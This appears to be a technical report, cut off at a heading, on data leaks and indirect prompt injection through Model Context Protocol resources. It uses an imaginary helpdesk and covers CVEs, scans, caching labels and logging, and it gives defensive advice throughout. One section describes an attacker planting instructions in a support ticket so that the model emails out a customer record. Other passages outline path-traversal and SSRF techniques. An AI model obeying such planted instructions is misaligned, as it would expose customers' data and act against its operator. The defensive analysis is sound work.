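# Data leaks and indirect prompt injection through resources in the Model Context Protocol

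## What is an MCP resource, and how does it reach a model?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as file stores, databases and web services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the problem behind it: a model with no connection to a user's calendar or tickets could only list steps for the user to carry out and guess at any data it could not access. Under MCP, a program connected to the outside system offers data and functions in a common format, and any application that supports the protocol can use them.

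In the Model Context Protocol, a resource is data offered for reading. It can be a file, a database record, a reply from a web service or a schema (the description of how a database is laid out). Applications give resources to a language model to work from, but the data may reach someone who has no right to it, and the model may treat text in the data as an instruction.

The current version of the specification, dated 2026-07-28, is the fifth. When it was released, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

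### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application the user works in, such as a chat app or a code editor. It controls what the model receives and which actions run. The server is a program that provides data and functions, either from the user's own machine or over the internet. The client is the part of the host that communicates with one server over MCP, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

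The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host most of the responsibility. The host controls which connections exist, enforces consent and security policy, and gathers material from all its clients. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

That separation ends in the model's context, which is all the text and other input the model has when it produces its next output. The host combines material from several servers there, so the model can read a confidential record from one server alongside a stranger's message from another.

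An imaginary helpdesk assistant makes this concrete. A company's support staff use it to answer customers. The helpdesk application is the host, and its servers offer four kinds of resource:

| Resource | Address | Who can write its text | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | `file:///policies/refunds.md` | Managers | All staff |
| Customer record | `crm://customers/{id}` | Staff, and customers who edit their own profile | Staff handling that customer |
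| Incoming ticket | `tickets://inbox/{id}` | Anyone who can write to the support address | Staff on the case |
| Database schema | `db://orders/schema` | Engineers | Engineers |

The assistant can also search past orders and send email. Most of the risks depend on the two right-hand columns. Outsiders write the tickets, only a few people should see the customer records, and the assistant may need both a ticket and a customer record to handle a single refund request.

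### Who decides to use what

Servers can offer prompts and tools as well as resources, and the three differ in who decides to use them. This division dates from the first revision, in which the Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) lists prompts as controlled by the user and resources as controlled by the application. A prompt is a template that the user invokes, for instance with a slash command. A tool is a function on the server that the model can ask the host to run. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the situation.

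In the helpdesk, an employee picks a "draft a refund reply" prompt from a menu. The application attaches the refund policy. After reading the ticket, the model issues a request to search past orders.

The labels describe intended use, but the specification lets hosts depart from it. The level of caution it recommends still depends on the label. It recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the page that defines resources, has no matching recommendation for reading a resource.

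### From the server's list to the model's context

Suppose an employee opens a refund case and the assistant needs the policy file. The client first sends the server a `resources/list` request. The server returns an entry for each resource it offers, with a URI (a text address that identifies the resource), a name and, optionally, a title, a description, a media type and a size. The list may depend on the authorization sent with the request, so a server can show each caller only the resources that caller has permission to access. The list must not depend on the connection. In the 2026 revision, every request is self-contained and includes its own credentials.

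Next the client sends `resources/read` with the URI of the policy file. The server returns the contents as text or, for something like an image, as encoded binary data. One read can return several items, such as every file in a requested folder. The reply also has caching fields that specify how long the client may reuse a copy. If the URI starts with `https://`, the client may fetch the page directly from the web, without the content passing through the server.

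A client can also subscribe to a resource. The server then notifies the client whenever the resource changes, and the client reads it again. The text behind a URI can therefore change after the employee who first attached it has looked it over.

So far the policy file has reached the client, and the model has seen none of it. What happens next is up to the host. The overview of the protocol's concepts limits its scope to the exchange itself: MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context," as the Model Context Protocol project puts it. A host could show the file in a side panel, cut it down, or copy it whole into the context. The specification gives three examples of how a host might bring resources in:

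- The user picks a resource from a list or a tree, as when an employee clicks on the refund policy.
- The user searches or filters the available resources, as when an employee types a customer's name and attaches the record that comes up.
- The application includes a resource automatically, by its own rules or because the model selected it, as when the helpdesk loads every new ticket into the assistant's context.

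Text can reach the model by the third route without anyone choosing that particular text. In the first two, people choose resources by name and description, so they check the contents less than it seems. An employee who attaches a ticket called "Refund for order 4471" may well want the model to read it so they don't have to.

Two features complicate the resource list. The first is the resource template, a URI pattern with blanks to fill in, such as the helpdesk's `crm://customers/{id}`. A client fetches the templates with a separate request, fills in the blank and reads the resulting address. One template can cover a hundred thousand customer records, none of which need to appear in the resource list. The specification's example, `file:///{path}`, covers the files in a project directory. A reviewer who checks only the resource list can badly underestimate how much data the server will return.

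Annotations are optional metadata on a resource, a template or a piece of returned content. `audience` indicates whether the content is intended for the user, the assistant (the model) or both. `priority` runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the resource is effectively required. A third annotation gives the date of the last change. Hosts can use annotations to filter resources or choose which to include first.

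The specification calls annotations hints, so a defender can't rely on hosts to follow them. An `audience` of "user" on a customer record keeps the record away from the model only if the host honours it. A badly behaved server can also give its own content the maximum priority of 1. Clients must treat annotations that describe a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The page on resources has no such rule for resource annotations, though the same caution makes sense there.

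### Resources inside tool results

A resource can also reach the model through a tool. The specification allows a tool result to include a link with the resource's URI and name, which the client can use to fetch the contents. The linked resource need not appear in the server's resource list. The server can instead embed the resource's full contents in the tool result, so the client doesn't have to read the resource separately.

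If a helpdesk ticket search returns five links, the host can still decide which tickets the model reads, but if it returns five embedded tickets, an employee who approved "search the inbox" has also let five strangers' messages into the context, probably without realizing it. "Retrieved content" here means all outside text that enters the context, whether a client read it as a resource or a tool returned it.

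### Which hosts support resources

Support for resources varies, even among Anthropic's own products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user types `@` to see resources from every connected server alongside local files, and the program fetches and attaches the resource the user names. Claude Code also gives the model tools for listing and reading resources, so the model can fetch one the user hasn't mentioned. For the Claude apps, Anthropic's *Building custom connectors* lists text and binary resources as supported and subscriptions as not yet supported. The Claude API, which developers use to build their own products, has a connector that handles only tool calls, according to Anthropic's documentation.

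Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, works much like Claude Code. A user refers to a resource with `@`, and when the user submits the message, Gemini CLI calls `resources/read` and adds the content to the conversation. Gemini CLI's *MCP resource tools* describes tools that let the model find and retrieve resources itself. Google has announced that another program, Antigravity CLI, replaces Gemini CLI for users on the unpaid tier and for Google One subscribers. The code editor Cursor also supports resources, according to Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

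According to the Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can list and read resources and supports templates, while ChatGPT supports only tools and interactive apps. Volunteers maintain that list, and it can lag behind the products. For example, it omits resource support for both Cursor and Gemini CLI. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* describes another use of resources, in which a server supplies interface pages that ChatGPT displays alongside the conversation for a person to view and click on. Claude Code leaves these pages out of the resources it suggests to the user, but the model can still read one by its URI.

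Microsoft has moved away from resources as a source of context. Its editor, VS Code, used to let users attach resources from a picker. GitHub's documentation gives the example of its own server, which offers the contents of code repositories this way. The picker belongs to an older component, the Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. In the Copilot sessions that replace it, the assistant reads resources only for interactive apps. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* advises server developers to return content in a tool result when the agent needs it for a task.

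So resources are only loosely "application-controlled" in practice. Users choose resources in some hosts, and the model can choose them in at least two of the most capable ones. In Copilot, data that might once have been a resource now tends to arrive as tool output.

### The two risks

Data leaks and indirect prompt injection, the two risks covered here, both come from reading resources. Hugging Face's *MCP Course* says that resources "typically present lower security risks than Tools" because they are read-only. That is right about the risk of a program deleting files or spending money, since reading a record changes nothing, but read-only access doesn't prevent leaks or injection.

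A data leak occurs when sensitive data reaches a person or system not entitled to it, whether by attack or by mistake. In the helpdesk, a server that skips a permission check might return a customer's record to an employee who doesn't work with that customer. This is a leak even though nobody attacked the system, and the employee may not notice it. The recipient can also be a machine, as when the host copies the record into a log that half the company can open. Exfiltration is the narrower case in which an attacker causes a system to send the data out.

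Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone other than the user or the operator (here, the company that runs the helpdesk) places instructions in retrieved content and the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to manipulate it. An attacker needs only the support address to reach the helpdesk assistant, not an account or password. The planted text has no effect until the host puts the ticket into the context and the model treats part of the ticket as a request, which can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of input. The damage depends on what other data and tools are available to the model. If the context also contains a customer record and the model has an email tool, the attacker could exfiltrate the record. Otherwise, the result might be a misleading summary or an undeserved refund.

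Either risk can occur without the other, and they need different fixes. A correct permission check on the customer database doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a ticket that the employee is allowed to read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls that mode "powerful but dangerous" and warns developers separately about prompt injections and about malicious servers that try to steal information.

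### What evidence about tools can show about resources

Much of the published evidence on these risks concerns tool results, but a good deal of the evidence on injection also applies to resources. A hostile ticket puts the same text in the model's context whether the host attached it as a resource or a search tool returned it. An experiment in which a model obeys instructions in a tool result is therefore good evidence that the model could obey the same instructions in a resource. The overlap is even closer in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, because when the model fetches a resource there, it does so by calling a tool.

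Attack success rates measured on tool results are a rough guide for resources, and could be too high or too low. A host may attach a resource to the user's own message but label a tool result as outside data, and a model trained to treat user messages and outside data differently could be easier to mislead in one than in the other. Exposure also differs, since an employee might attach two resources in a morning while an agent makes hundreds of tool calls.

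Evidence about leaks depends more on the particular server. A missing permission check in a tool that looks up customers doesn't prove that the code that answers `resources/read` lacks one too, since a developer may have written that code separately and with more care. But the same kinds of mistakes are likely in both, because each takes an identifier from a caller and must check what that caller is allowed to see.

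## How do servers return data the requester should not see?

In the leaks this section covers, a person or program sends a read request and the server returns data it should have withheld, because it lacks a check, checks the wrong thing, or checks only part of the request. No one has to deceive a model. Web developers have dealt with most of these faults for decades.

The Model Context Protocol specification addresses several of the ways servers can leak data. The December 2026 draft of its page on resources lists five security considerations. In standards of this kind, MUST marks a requirement for conformance, while SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason.

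| What the server has to do | Strength |
|---|---|
| Validate all resource URIs | MUST |
| Put access controls on sensitive resources | SHOULD |
| Encode binary data properly | MUST |
| Check resource permissions before operations | SHOULD |
| Sanitize file paths when serving `file://` resources, so that requests can't reach other directories | MUST |

Both rules about who may read what are recommendations (SHOULD), so a server that gives every customer record to every caller could still claim to conform. The leniency makes some sense, because a server that publishes public documents doesn't need to restrict access, and a server on the user's own machine usually runs with that user's permissions.

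A server MAY vary its resource list with the caller's permissions, but leaving a record off the list doesn't by itself stop a caller from reading it. An employee who knows a customer's ID can fill in the template `crm://customers/{id}` and request the record directly, so the server has to check permissions on each read as well as when it builds the list.

### Paths that lead out of the shared folder

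Path traversal is a flaw that lets a crafted file name reach files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. Langflow, IBM's open-source program for building AI workflows, had such a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-7646, in its handling of `resources/read`. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* explains that a user could read arbitrary files from the server by sending a file name in which the steps out of the folder were URL-encoded, meaning that their characters were replaced with codes. Those files included other users' uploaded documents, Langflow's database, its environment variables and the secret it uses to sign login tokens.

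IBM rates the Langflow flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needs a low-privilege account but no help from another user. The flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.3, and version 1.11.0 fixes it. MITRE's CVE record, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* (2026), listed no known exploitation when it came out on 5 August.

The score probably understates the harm because it counts only the loss of confidentiality. Someone with the signing secret could normally forge a login token for another user and then change things as well as read them. Upgrading doesn't make a leaked secret safe again, so an operator who suspects that someone used the flaw should also replace the signing secret and any keys stored in the environment variables.

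The MCP project made related mistakes in its own example code. Its reference filesystem server is meant to give an application access only to the folders an operator allows. In July 2025, the project fixed two flaws that let applications bypass this limit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate with reporting both.

In CVE-2025-53110, the server accepted any path that began with the same characters as an allowed folder. If an operator allowed `/data/policies`, the server would also accept `/data/policies-private`. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) lists a high severity score of 7.3 for this flaw. CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a link inside an allowed folder could give access to files the operator never meant to share.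 Version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws.

A check on the name alone is weak because one file can have many names. The name can be in encoded form, take a detour through another folder or pass through a link, and the check will catch only the forms its developer thought of. The server should therefore work out where the name leads before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Decode the name, so that no character is still hidden behind a code.
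2. Join the name to the shared folder and work through any steps up or down.
3. Follow symbolic links to the real location.
4. Compare that location with the shared folder by whole folder names, since matching the first characters isn't enough.
5. Open the location that passed the check, not the name the client sent.

The check also has to cover the whole path. Langflow checked file paths, but not the part that came from a workflow's identifier. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* disclosed that this gap let people without an account read arbitrary files (CVE-2026-18899, fixed in 1.11.2). Their requests went to Langflow's workflow-building code rather than its MCP code, but an MCP server that assembles a path from several parts can make the same mistake.

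The official Python development kit now does some of this work for developers. When a client fills in a resource template, the kit decodes each value and then, by default, rejects three kinds, which the Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety* sets out:

- values that would climb out of the starting folder
- absolute paths, including Windows paths that begin with a drive letter
- values that contain a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of a name

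The kit rejects the request before the developer's code runs, and it doesn't then try a more permissive template. The client gets the same error as for a resource that doesn't exist, so an attacker learns less from it.

These default checks look only at the text of the value, so a symbolic link with an ordinary name gets past them. For files, the kit provides a separate function, `safe_join`, which resolves the path and confirms that it is inside the shared folder. The documentation calls the default checks a "heuristic pre-filter" and treats `safe_join` as the real boundary, but developers have to call it themselves. They can also turn the default checks off, and anyone who builds on the kit's low-level server has to add those checks manually.

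Only a rough estimate exists of how common these flaws are. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 public MCP servers in July 2026 and flagged 24 (about 6%) for mishandling resource URIs. The test could flag a server just because a reply differed in length from the normal one. Padilla, working alone, confirmed 68 flaws of all kinds by hand and advises treating the counts for each type as estimates.

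### Missing or wrong permission checks

Before a server returns a private record, it must check who is asking (authentication) and whether that caller is allowed to see it (authorization). The authorization context is the identity and permissions behind a request, and an access token usually carries it.

Langflow had several flaws of this kind in 2026. In versions 1.0.0 to 1.8.4, CVE-2026-7664, which IBM rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let people without an account reach protected project resources and run MCP operations. IBM's *Unauthenticated Flow Execution via Webhook Endpoint in Langflow OSS* (2026) attributes the flaw to poor authorization at one of Langflow's MCP endpoints, but the bulletin's summary describes a different problem, a web address that ran any user's workflow without a login.

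Two days later, IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* (2026) gave a clearer account of a related flaw, CVE-2026-7663. Langflow accepted MCP messages over two transports, or ways of carrying messages across a network. One checked who owned a project, but the other skipped that check for projects that used OAuth, a standard for giving an application access to an account without sharing the password. Through the second transport, a stranger could read other users' files and workflow definitions and run tools with an administrator's privileges.

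More disclosures followed. None of these five flaws requires an account:

| Flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | Fault | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7664 | 21 June | Poor authorization at an MCP endpoint | 9.8 | 1.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-7663 | 23 June | One transport skipped the ownership check | 9.1 | 1.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-8446 | 31 July | Callers could bypass authentication on projects using OAuth | 7.5 | 1.11.0 |
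| CVE-2026-18891 | 21 August | The default setting did not require a key | 8.2 | 1.11.2 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | 28 October | Automatic login gave strangers an administrator session | 9.8 | 1.13.0 |

IBM described the August flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier one, and *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports the same about the October flaw. An operator who installed 1.9.1 in June but no later updates was still exposed to the other four flaws. Trent found no confirmed exploitation of the October flaws as of early November, but attackers had already used an older Langflow flaw, also a missing authentication check, in ransomware campaigns.

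Langflow was vulnerable partly because of where it put its ownership checks. If each transport has its own copy of the check, one copy can be missing or out of date. It is safer to put the check in the code that fetches the data, which every transport has to use. The August flaw instead occurred because Langflow's set of modes that required a key left out the default mode. If Langflow had listed the modes that allow anonymous access, a mode left out by mistake would have refused anonymous users.

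A server with an elaborate permission system can still leave part of a request unchecked. Researchers at Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers. The server for the database Apache Doris verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and inspected each query. It didn't inspect the database name sent with the query, so a caller could put database commands in that field (CVE-2025-66335). The server for another database, Apache Pinot, let anyone who could reach it over the network run queries without logging in (CVE-2026-49257, severity 10.0 out of 10).

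A server can also return someone else's data to a caller who is properly logged in. Asana, which makes software for managing teamwork, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could expose one organization's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025) notes that no external attack caused the incident. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, and the exposed data could include task details, comments and uploaded files. SANS NewsBites reported that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection.

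Lyons, writing in The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The server might have looked up the wrong organization, or a cache shared between customers might have returned one customer's data to another. Defenders can test for this kind of bug by logging in as a user from one organization and requesting another organization's records. Testing only whether the server rejects users who aren't logged in would miss a bug like Asana's.

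### How many servers let anyone in?

Several researchers have scanned the internet for MCP servers that require no login. Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, published an early scan in 2025. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger one in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), and Padilla's study followed in July 2026.

| Scan | Sample | Result |
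|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 servers checked by hand, out of 1,862 found | All 119 listed their tools without authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 3,233 (41%) had no authentication |
| Padilla, one discovery run | 464 live servers | 106 (23%) let callers run tools without credentials |
| Padilla, full tests | 414 servers | 380 (92%) lacked OAuth |

Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) incorrectly reports the 92% figure as the share of servers with no authentication at all, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Padilla also excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, so the sample omits many of the better-protected ones. The 41% and 23% figures are better guides to how many public servers are open to anyone. They differ partly because the researchers looked for servers in different places.

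Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, put online without authentication. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. This exposure is now listed as CVE-2025-61510.

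Servers that require a login can expose data too. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample was again skewed towards permissive servers, since it included only those that let new applications register automatically and excluded 316 because of strict corporate access controls.

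Padilla attributes the open servers to the protocol's history. MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, where the operating system already separates users. Support for servers on the open internet came later, and common setup tools still produce a server with no authentication unless the developer adds it.

Internet scans provide less evidence about resources than about tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 public MCP services in late April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May, though its scanner had started only on 24 April and was still finding existing services. In its breakdown of what servers offered, resources accounted for about 7% and tools for 88%. Internet scans also miss servers inside company networks and on users' own machines, where many internal records are likely to be.

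Automated risk ratings are even weaker evidence. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a result the study's researchers considered unreliable. Schipper's scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### Servers that fetch an address for the caller

Some servers fetch whatever is at a web address supplied by the caller and return it. If the caller can choose an address the server should never contact, the server has a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The server may be inside a company's network, where it can reach systems that the caller can't. On a rented cloud machine, it may also reach the metadata service, an internal service that can return the machine's credentials.

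Resources can create this risk even when their URIs don't look like web links. The specification recommends `https://` URIs only when the client can fetch the page itself. When the server downloads the content from the web, the specification recommends a different URI scheme.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that five organizations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported the flaws to all five.

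The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox has the most detailed official record. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.0. The Toolbox cleaned up the input it received from callers, but then followed redirects, in which one web address sends the visitor on to another, without checking where they led. A request could pass the input checks and still reach an internal system.

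According to Mohiuddin, one tool in a JPMorgan server checked addresses against a list of approved domains, but a second tool fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the adaptation introduced the flaw.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake. The five cases support him, but he found them by looking for the flaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Padilla's tests flagged 29 of 414 servers, or 7%, partly based on timing. In one confirmed case, a document server took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the address of the cloud metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service. The test retrieved nothing from it, however, so it doesn't prove that the server would have returned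 credentials.

As with file paths, the server needs to check where an address leads. A host name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later when the server connects. An Internet-Draft by the same researcher, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, recommends these defences:

- Check the numerical network address at the moment of connection, and block private and internal ranges.
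- Don't follow redirects by default. If the server has to follow them, apply the same check to each new destination.
- Restrict the server's outgoing traffic at the level of the operating system or container, so that a mistake in the program's own checks doesn't open the whole network.

The draft was one person's proposal to an internet standards body, and it expired on 3 December 2026. It also claims that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, but the specification sets mandatory ("MUST") requirements for resources. The draft's engineering advice is still sound, and Google's fix follows part of it, with lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against changing host names. A simpler option for a server that needs only a few known sites is to accept those and refuse everything else.

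### Resources that contain too much

Sometimes a caller is allowed to read a resource, but the resource includes data the caller should not see. Suppose the helpdesk offers its whole policies folder as a single resource, and a manager saves a list of customers under investigation for fraud in that folder. Every employee who loads the folder now receives the list. To prevent this, the server has to check the caller's permissions for each file it returns, even if the caller may open the folder.

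Configuration data is risky because it often combines harmless settings with passwords and keys. In the MCP server for the database ArcadeDB, a tool for viewing settings didn't filter out a secret token used between the database's machines. Adversa AI reports that anyone with the token could impersonate the most powerful account (CVE-2026-67357, score 7.7, fixed in 26.7.3). A configuration file offered as a resource would have the same problem.

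The usual fix is to store secrets elsewhere and return only settings that a developer has approved. Filtering out fields with names like "password" is less reliable, because a secret may be stored under a different name.

Censys found a server, spread across 18 hosts, that appeared to have this fault but that it concluded was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. The server's resources seemed to contain a company's production database settings and many API keys, but none of the data appeared to be genuine. A scan that counted exposed keys without examining them would have wrongly recorded a major leak.

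Akamai found that an MCP server for Alibaba's database service could give table structures to anyone who reached it, without a login (CVE-2026-9680). These structures contain no customer records, but the table and column names can help an attacker work out what to request next. Alibaba classed the report as "not applicable" for a fix, and Akamai lists all versions as affected.

A model that writes database queries needs part of the schema. The helpdesk assistant needs the columns for orders and refunds, but not those for staff salaries. An operator can give the server a database account that can access only the relevant tables, so even a request for the full schema returns only those.

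The database can also enforce permissions for each caller. Adversa AI describes a setup for Oracle's MCP server in which the caller's role determines which database connections are available, and the database can use the same role to filter rows. If a developer forgets a check in the MCP server, the database still applies its own.

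## Where does resource data go after it has been read?

Suppose the helpdesk's server makes no mistakes. An employee asks for a customer's record, and the server returns it after confirming that the employee handles that customer. The employee's host now has a copy that the server doesn't control, and that copy can end up in places whose readers the server never checked.

| Where the data goes | How it gets there | Who may then see it |
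|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | A gateway keeps the reply to save a second request | Other users of the gateway |
| Model provider | The host sends the context to a model that another company runs | That company |
| Logs and traces | Programs along the route record the request | Engineers and monitoring companies |
| Saved conversation or memory | The host stores the chat, or notes from it | Anyone who opens the chat, or a later task |
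| The model's answer | The model quotes or summarizes the record | Whoever receives the answer |
| Another connected server | The model puts details into a tool call | That server's operator |

None of this requires an attack, though an attacker who has injected instructions can use some of the same routes on purpose.

### The caching rules

A cache stores a server's reply so that a program can answer a repeated request without contacting the server again. The risk of a leak is greatest when many people share one cache, as when a company sends all its employees' MCP traffic through a single gateway.

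The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to include two fields, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`, in their completed replies to six requests: `resources/read`, `server/discover` (used to find out what the server supports), and the four requests that list resources, resource templates, tools and prompts.

`ttlMs` ("time to live") is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat a reply as fresh after receiving it. After that, the client should fetch the data again the next time it needs it. A value of 0 makes the reply stale on arrival, and clients should treat a missing or negative value as 0. If the server sends notice of a change, the reply becomes stale immediately.

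A client doesn't have to delete a copy when it expires, and may keep serving it if the server is down or the network fails. Permissions can also change before a copy expires. An employee who is removed from a case at 10:01 can keep reading the cached customer record until it expires, because those reads never reach the server that would refuse them.

`cacheScope` has two possible values:

- `"public"` means that the reply contains no user-specific data. Any client, gateway or proxy may store it and serve it to any user.
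- `"private"` means that the reply contains data not meant for sharing between callers. A cache may reuse it only within the same authorization context, so a different access token requires a different cache.

A cache matches a new request to a stored reply using a key made up of the request's method and any parameters that affect the result. For `resources/read`, the key contains the method name and the URI, but not the caller's identity. The rule about authorization contexts keeps private replies apart, but nothing separates one caller's public reply from another's. Clients must not cache a reply if the server had to ask for extra input before completing it, because the key leaves out that input too.

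The specification warns that a cache may share a reply marked public between callers, even if the reply came from an endpoint that requires a login. Servers must therefore apply access controls and must not rely on `cacheScope` alone. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, part of the Python development kit's documentation, calls the field "a label, not a lock".

### Five minutes with the wrong label

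Suppose the helpdesk offers a resource at `crm://my-customers` that returns the names, phone numbers and open complaints of the requesting employee's assigned customers. The URI is the same for every employee, but the contents differ. A developer copies the caching settings from the refund policy, so the server marks each reply `"public"` with a `ttlMs` of 300000 (five minutes). All employees connect through one gateway that shares public replies.

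1. At 10:00, Ana reads the resource. The server checks her token and returns her customers, and the gateway stores the reply.
2. At 10:02, Ben reads the same URI. The gateway finds a fresh copy and gives him Ana's customers.
3. At 10:05, Ana's copy becomes stale.
4. At 10:06, Chloe reads the resource. The gateway fetches it again and stores her customers, which it will give to anyone who asks before 10:11, including Ana.

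During the first five minutes, anyone who reads the URI through the gateway can receive Ana's data. Each time the gateway's copy expires, it is replaced by the next reader's data, which later readers can then receive. Nobody sees an error message, and if Ben's assistant loads the list automatically, he may not notice the unfamiliar names. They can stay in his saved conversation long after the gateway's copy expires.

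The outcome depends on both the label and the server's own check:

| Label | Does the server check who is asking? | What Ben receives at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Ana's customers, because his request never reaches the server |
| Public | No | Ana's customers |
| Private | Yes | His own customers |
| Private | No | Whatever the server returns, which could be Ana's customers |

An extra permission check at the gateway wouldn't necessarily help. Ben is allowed to read `crm://my-customers`, so he would pass a check that covered only that. Putting the employee's ID in the URI would give each list its own key, so Ben would no longer get Ana's list by accident. But he could still request Ana's URI, and if the reply were public, the gateway could give it to him.

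The same wrong label can also have different effects in different software. A gateway built with the Python kit keeps even public replies separate for each user unless its operator turns on `share_public`. In the TypeScript kit, clients that use the same store share public replies automatically, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses* page. The page also warns that a shared store can leak private replies if the operator doesn't set `cachePartition`, the identifier that separates users. The Python kit requires such an identifier for any custom store.

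The Python documentation advises operators to base the label on a verified credential, such as the user identified by an access token. A user ID alone may not be enough if one person holds two tokens with different permissions, because the specification requires a separate cache for each authorization context.

### What happens when a developer sets nothing

Both fields come from the proposal SEP-2549, *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026). The proposal is inconsistent about a missing `cacheScope`. A comment in its schema gives "public" as the default, but its compatibility section says the field is required because there is no safe default for older servers. Its security discussion covers only the risk of excessively long caching times, which it considers minimal. The final specification adds the warning about public replies.

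The official Python, TypeScript, C# and PHP kits have a safer default for sending. If the developer sets nothing, servers built with them send a `ttlMs` of 0 and a `cacheScope` of "private". The PHP kit's documentation, the Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, calls this combination "a flat refusal to let anything be cached".

The kits differ in how they read a reply with no `cacheScope`. The Python client treats it as private. The C# kit's reference page, the Model Context Protocol's *Enum CacheScope*, tells clients to treat it as public. *Add SEP-2549 caching hints (ttlMs and cacheScope) to cacheable results*, by the C# code's programmer, tarekgh (2026), explains that private is the safe value to send, but that clients must follow the proposal's public default when they read. The C# code also treats an unrecognized value as public.

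A missing `cacheScope` often poses little risk, because a server that omits it will often omit `ttlMs` too, which makes the reply stale on arrival. The danger arises if a server sends a positive `ttlMs` without `cacheScope`, or if a gateway's operator sets a default caching time. Anyone building a shared cache should treat a reply without `cacheScope` as private.

### Logs and traces

A read can leave a record even if no cache stores the reply. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires every `resources/read` request to repeat the resource's URI in the `Mcp-Name` HTTP header. This lets gateways route and inspect requests without opening the message body, but it also lets them log the URI.

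Suppose the helpdesk identifies customers by email address, as in `crm://customers/maria@example.com`. Every system along the route that records this header then has Maria's email address, whether or not it records the reply. Developers can choose which tool parameters to copy into headers, but they can't keep a resource's URI out of this one. Clients encode unusual characters in Base64, but the Model Context Protocol project points out that this provides no confidentiality, since anyone can decode it. A random customer number in the URI would reveal much less.

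Traces, which follow one request through several systems, can also contain the resource's address. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, part of a widely used standard for traces, defines a field for the full resource URI. Recording the content of prompts and replies is optional. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, describes that content as sensitive.

A server can also send log messages over MCP to the client, which may store them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) prohibits these messages from containing credentials, personal identifying information or internal details that could help an attacker. Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, still marks their content as personal data in its conventions, because developers can put user data in the messages. The MCP project has deprecated this logging, but it will work until at least July 2027.

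The ban doesn't cover log files that a server or host writes for itself. The MCP Security Standard's *Secret Redaction in Logs*, a community proposal, recommends testing those by calling a tool with an API key and confirming that the key doesn't appear in the log. A defender could test resources the same way by reading a made-up customer's record and searching every log and trace for the customer's name.

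### The model provider, saved chats and answers

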